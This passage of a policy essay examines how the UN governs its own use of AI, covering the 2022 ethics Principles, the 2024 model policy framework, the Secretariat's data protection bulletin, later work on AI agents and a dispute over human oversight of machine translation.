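Fournier-Tombs's comparison with the Brussels Effect is weak. EU rules spread mainly because companies want to sell to the EU's hundreds of millions of relatively wealthy consumers, and it is often cheaper to make one product that meets EU rules than different versions for different countries. Other governments may then adopt similar rules, sometimes with the support of companies that already comply. The UN has no consumer market, and it buys far too little technology to have the same effect. Because she modelled her proposal on the EU's, a country that copied the UN's rules would largely be copying the EU's proposal.

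The UN could still influence countries by example. Its agencies often run registration and aid programmes jointly with governments, and they could write their own standards into the agreements for these programmes. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) makes a more modest claim than the 2021 abstract. It argues that standards for the UN's own AI would support its efforts to develop international law and demonstrate its accountability. This is plausible because the UN is in a weak position to ask states to accept limits it does not accept itself. But governments can act before the UN does, as the EU has.

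Rogers saw internal rules as the minimum and wanted the UN to look next at ways to bind states. The argument for a Security Council resolution was that AI threatens international security, which is the Council's responsibility. States could choose whether to join a treaty, but Rogers acknowledged that those that prioritise AI might not want outside regulation and possible penalties. Going through the Council would not easily overcome their opposition, since the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto a resolution.

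By 2023, Fournier-Tombs was also working on rules for states. The paper with Siddiqui and two law professors was a UNU-CPR note intended to inform the Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI. Its proposal borrows elements from the international bodies for civil aviation, nuclear energy and climate science. A convention would set out general principles, and working groups would regularly update more detailed standards. Scientists would assess the state of AI at least once a year. Companies and civil society groups could take part in meetings, but only states could vote.

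Two points in the note are relevant to the gaps in the 2021 proposal. One of the mechanisms that Fournier-Tombs and colleagues suggested would monitor human rights and might receive complaints, although it was meant to oversee AI worldwide rather than the UN's own systems. They also reported that feminist and other civil society groups had objected to the EU's risk levels because a use that is high-risk for most people may be unacceptable for marginalised groups. This matters for the UN because many of the people in its databases are refugees or depend on food aid. On the UN's own use of AI, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues did not repeat the call for a single internal regulation, but suggested that the UN work out in more detail the ethical principles it had adopted in 2022.

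## What the UN has adopted since

### The 2022 Principles

The ethical principles that Fournier-Tombs and colleagues wanted the UN to work out in more detail began as advice to governments. In November 2019, UNESCO's member states asked the agency to prepare a non-binding Recommendation on the ethics of AI. Twenty-four experts wrote a first draft in May 2020, and UNESCO's General Conference adopted the final text in November 2021. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the UN Chief Executives Board's overview of its work on the subject, a committee of UN organisations approved comments for the experts in July 2020 and was also considering what the UN system itself could do about AI ethics.

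After UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, an inter-agency working group with nearly 50 members turned it into principles for the UN's own use of AI. UNESCO and the Secretariat's technology office led the drafting of the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The Board's High-level Committee on Programmes took up the draft in July 2022 and approved it, and the Board endorsed it that September.

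There is no evidence that Fournier-Tombs's article influenced the Principles. The CEB's accounts of their origin credit the UNESCO Recommendation and do not mention her, and the UN's work on AI ethics was under way before she published.

Two of the ten principles concern whether to use AI at all. An organisation should do no harm, and it should have a defined purpose for which the system is necessary and proportionate. Four concern the system's quality and effects: safety and security, fairness and non-discrimination, sustainability, and privacy and data protection. The remaining four, on people's control over AI, are human autonomy and oversight, transparency and explainability, responsibility and accountability, and inclusion and participation. Most of the list follows UNESCO's. The UN's main changes were to make "do no harm" a separate principle and to replace UNESCO's principles on public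 literacy and multi-stakeholder governance with the one on inclusion and participation.

The principle on human oversight is the most demanding. Staff must be able to decide whether to use a system in a given situation and to override its decisions. UNESCO's text advises against leaving life-and-death decisions to AI, and the UN's version extends this to other decisions that affect a person's fundamental rights. Cutting off a refugee's food would surely be such a decision, so a system that removed people from a ration list without human involvement would breach the Principles.

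Under the principle on explanation, organisations should tell people when AI has informed a decision that may affect their rights, services or benefits, and give the reasons in a form they can understand. The EU AI Act gives people a comparable right only for high-risk systems. Under the principle on accountability, organisations should set up impact assessments, audits and whistle-blower protection, make a human or a legal entity responsible for every AI-based decision, and investigate any harm.

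As written, these standards would have addressed several of the complaints about biometric registration. But the Principles do not name anyone who must approve a system before its use, and set no penalty for an organisation that ignores them. Like any text agreed in the CEB, they do not bind an organisation until it brings them into force.

### The 2024 model policy framework

The UN then set out to turn the Principles into a procedure. In October 2023, the CEB's two main committees decided to set up a task force on the UN's own use of AI. The UN High-level Committee on Management's *Terms of Reference* (2024) tasked it with developing a "System-wide Normative and Operational Framework". By the time the committee adopted the result in Bern in October 2024, it had become a "framework for a model policy", a template each organisation can use to write its own rules.

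The template is much closer than the Principles to Fournier-Tombs's proposal. An organisation assesses an AI system's impact and assigns the system one of four risk levels. The organisation may prohibit a system at the highest level. Evaluators should be independent of the system's developers, and the organisation should review the assessment at least every 24 months. The framework also provides for a complaints route, which her proposal lacked.

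If WFP adopted the template for its tool that spots anomalies in registrations, for example, it would have to assess what happens to a family that the tool wrongly flags. Someone outside the development team would have to check the work, and the family could complain. The maximum interval between reviews is 24 months, which would be a long time for this tool. A war or a flood can change who registers within weeks, and a model trained on last year's families may flag this year's as suspicious. WFP could choose to review the tool more often.

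The template's weakness is who makes the decisions. Evaluators who are independent of the developers may still report to the same director. The official who decides how to treat the risks the evaluators find may also need the tool to meet a deadline or a budget. Fournier-Tombs wanted authorisation that an aid worker could rely on, and a manager's acceptance of a risk gives less assurance.

The framework is also "not mandatory". This seems to contradict the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-eighth session* (2024), which describes "minimum standards, such as mandatory risk assessments". Probably, an organisation that follows the template has to include risk assessments in its policy, but no organisation has to follow the template. The report describes this flexibility as deliberate, so that organisations could fit their policies to their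 own operations. There is a case for this, since the Universal Postal Union faces different risks from a refugee agency. But the agencies with the riskiest systems are also free to ignore the template.

### The Secretariat's data protection policy

The UN has a binding rule that covers some uses of AI, although AI is not its main subject. On 13 March 2024, the United Nations (2024) issued a data protection and privacy policy for the Secretariat as a Secretary-General's bulletin. The UN first numbered it ST/SGB/2024/1 and then reissued it as ST/SGB/2024/3, according to the United Nations library catalogue.

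The bulletin applies to personal data that the Secretariat processes or that others process on its behalf, including data about aid recipients and staff. It also covers "non-personal data in a sensitive context", meaning information that identifies nobody but could still put people at risk. A forecast of refugees' routes might qualify. Other non-personal data falls outside the policy. OCHA's rule for releasing drought aid in Burkina Faso relied on seasonal rain forecasts, so the bulletin would probably not apply to it, even though an error could delay aid to thousands of people.

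The bulletin requires an impact assessment whenever an office uses AI to process data that the bulletin covers. It also requires one for large amounts of personal data, sensitive data such as biometrics, and automated decisions that significantly affect people. The assessment should normally describe the system, its purpose, the possible harm to individuals and groups, and the safeguards. It should also consider whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and whether it would be better not to process the data.

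The "data steward", normally the head of the office concerned, carries out the assessment and decides how to act on its findings. The steward may consult the Secretariat's Chief Data Protection and Privacy Officer but does not have to. This is close to the self-assessment that the EU allows for most high-risk systems, except that the UN has no regulator to oversee it. However, the chief officer can review any processing on their own initiative and reports directly to the Secretary-General, and the UN's internal oversight office may carry out audits "from time to time".

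The bulletin does not prohibit automated decisions, which it defines as those made "without review or intervention by a natural person". Its main rule is that offices should generally tell people if such a decision would significantly affect them, and people can ask. They have no right to demand that a human decide instead or to learn the logic behind the decision. The definition is narrow. If an official approves a list of names that a program has produced, the decision is arguably no longer automated, even if the official spends only a few seconds on each name. The office would still need an impact assessment, because the use of AI triggers one regardless of how much a human is involved.

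#### Remedies under the bulletin

Someone who believes the Secretariat is misusing their data can ask it to show them the data, correct it, delete it or stop using it. They have to show that the request is "well founded", which may be difficult if they do not know what the Secretariat holds. The data steward decides, and can refuse for many reasons, including that the request would be too onerous with the resources available. If the General Assembly or the Security Council directly determined the processing, the steward must refuse and the person has no further recourse.

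In most other cases, the person has 30 days to ask for a review by the Data Protection and Privacy Committee, whose members are Secretariat staff who advise independently. The committee makes a recommendation to the Under-Secretary-General for management, who makes the final decision. A staff member may then be able to use the UN's internal justice system. Anyone else depends on whatever dispute settlement the Secretary-General has provided in a contract or a separate rule, and an aid recipient is unlikely to have a contract with the UN.

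This procedure protects people more than the complaints route in a voluntary template, because Secretariat offices have to follow it. But it remedies misuse of data, not bad decisions. For example, a person could get a wrong birth date corrected and still have no right under the bulletin to the rations they lost because of the error.

Because the policy is a bulletin, it does not cover the biometric databases of UNHCR and WFP. One of its stated purposes is to provide a basis for harmonising the policies of other UN organisations, but those organisations would have to choose to follow it.

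The table compares her proposal with the three texts.

| | Binding force | Coverage | Approval before use | Outside review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fournier-Tombs's proposal (2021) | Binding | The UN's own AI, including that of agencies | Yes, for high-risk systems | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2022 Principles | None | UN system | No procedure | Calls for audits, but names no outside body | Calls for investigation of harm, but sets no procedure |
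| 2024 model policy framework | None until an organisation adopts its own policy | Organisations that choose to use it | Impact assessment; the responsible official decides how to treat risks | Evaluators independent of the developers, but possibly colleagues | Complaints route |
| 2024 data protection bulletin | Binding | Secretariat only; personal data and sensitive non-personal data | Impact assessment when AI processes the data; the head of the office decides | None; internal advice and audits | Requests about data, with internal review |

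The bulletin gives a rough idea of how long a binding AI rule might take. One of its purposes is to implement data protection principles that the CEB's management committee adopted in October 2018, almost five and a half years before the bulletin. At the same pace, the 2022 Principles would lead to a bulletin on AI in early 2028.

### Coordination in 2025 and 2026

Both groups that wrote the UN's AI texts have since closed. The management committee ended its task force when it adopted the framework in October 2024, and left further coordination to existing bodies. The inter-agency working group that drafted the Principles finished its mandate in October 2025. Closing the groups was reasonable because they had completed their main tasks, but it left no specialised group to check whether organisations used the texts.

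Much of the practical work passed to the Digital and Technology Network, where the UN's technology managers meet. The CEB had endorsed the Principles two months before the release of ChatGPT, and the UN was now building agents, which are AI systems that can choose steps, use software and act with little supervision. At the network's October 2025 meeting, Henrietta Ridley of UNICEF argued that the older principles were still essential but that agents needed additional rules, such as letting people see and change an agent's goals and requiring human approval for some of its actions.

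The UN Chief Executives Board's *Meeting Report* (2025) shows that the managers recommended a UN-wide strategy on AI agents, with common safety checks and ethical reviews. A task team was to produce a draft for the management committee and the Board by mid-2026. The managers were less sure about building a shared agent. In a survey before the meeting, about 70 percent of respondents rated the need for one as moderate, low or non-existent, although support rose in a live poll during the discussion.

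The network met again in Valencia in May 2026 and called for a "UN-wide AI baseline" covering governance, security, responsible AI and common benchmarks. Its recommendations and next steps did not mention the strategy. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Session Report* (2026) does not explain how the baseline relates to the strategy. The baseline may have absorbed it, or the task team may have been working on its draft separately.

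The argument for a baseline came partly from a survey of 23 UN organisations, which the Boston Consulting Group presented in Valencia. Nineteen months after the management committee had adopted its template, many of them still lacked mature governance frameworks, clear accountability and consistent oversight of AI. The survey did not measure how many organisations had used the template, but it suggests that a voluntary template had not fixed these weaknesses. In a separate survey about Mythos, a powerful model from the AI company Anthropic, many agencies said their existing policies only partly covered new risks to data, accountability and oversight.

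The planned baseline would be more useful than another list of principles if it set tests that a system had to pass before an agency expanded its use. The technology managers discussed review checkpoints of this kind, but they also wanted a package that agencies could adapt to their own circumstances, and their network cannot compel agencies to use it.

The management committee could give the baseline more weight. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of 51st Session* (2026), on the committee's April meeting, lists topics including staff pay, disability inclusion and shared services, but not AI policy. The committee usually meets again in the autumn. Its report on the October 2024 session is dated two months after the meeting, so any decision on AI from autumn 2026 may not be public yet.

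#### Whether a binding AI rule exists

The CEB's overview of its work lists the Principles and the model policy framework, but no binding rule on AI for the whole UN system. It is less certain whether the Secretariat has one, because the UN's list of the Secretary-General's bulletins ends in October 2024 and would not show a later bulletin on AI.

Some of the agencies' own rules require approval before use. WHO's *Internal facing*, a list of permitted and forbidden uses of AI, bars staff from translating official communications, publications or governing-body documents with tools that are not under a WHO contract, unless WHO's translation team has reviewed and approved the use. This rule applies to translation tools, not to systems that decide who receives aid.

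There is also no sign of a UN-wide inspection of high-risk AI systems. The 2025 audit of WFP's Palantir partnership was internal to WFP.

### Human oversight in the language services

People now disagree about what human oversight of translation means in practice. In late November 2026, reporters asked the Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, whether AI was replacing UN staff. He replied that the aim was to make people more efficient, not to eliminate jobs, and that the UN used AI in analysis and translation "always, always with a human in the loop" (Deen, *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*, 2026).

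Naïma Abdellaoui, who revises translations at the UN's Geneva office and represents staff there, disputed this a few days later in *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (2026). Abdellaoui wrote that managers were leaving retired translators' posts empty and raising productivity standards, partly because they expected AI to save time. The remaining staff had to check more machine output under tighter deadlines. In Abdellaoui's view, a translator in that position does not exercise meaningful oversight and simply takes the blame for the system's mistakes. Dujarric had acknowledged at the same briefing that the UN had cut about 20 percent of staff in the previous year and that technology had led to the loss of some posts.

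Abdellaoui was writing as a staff representative and gave no figures for the language services. Budget cuts would probably have left some posts empty even without AI. The argument about oversight is stronger because it does not depend on why the posts are empty. Errors in fluent text are hard to spot, and AI does not work equally well in all six official languages, so a single productivity target leaves some translators with more mistakes to find in the same time. The 2022 Principles require that people be able to override an AI system, which translators cannot do if they have no time to read the text properly.

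The CEB recently endorsed another model policy, for AI in language services. UN organisations had been working on joint guidance since at least October 2025, through an initiative with 28 participants. According to Abdellaoui, the policy encourages managers to consult staff and acknowledges a risk of "de-professionalization", but it is non-binding and makes no guarantees about staffing or workload.

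Abdellaoui wants binding negotiations with staff before managers make decisions about AI that affect jobs, independent checks of productivity standards for each language, and a right to reject unreliable output without retaliation. Managers may resist binding negotiations, since they would limit managers' control over staffing when money is short. The right to reject output should be easier to accept, because the UN already says that a human has the final word.
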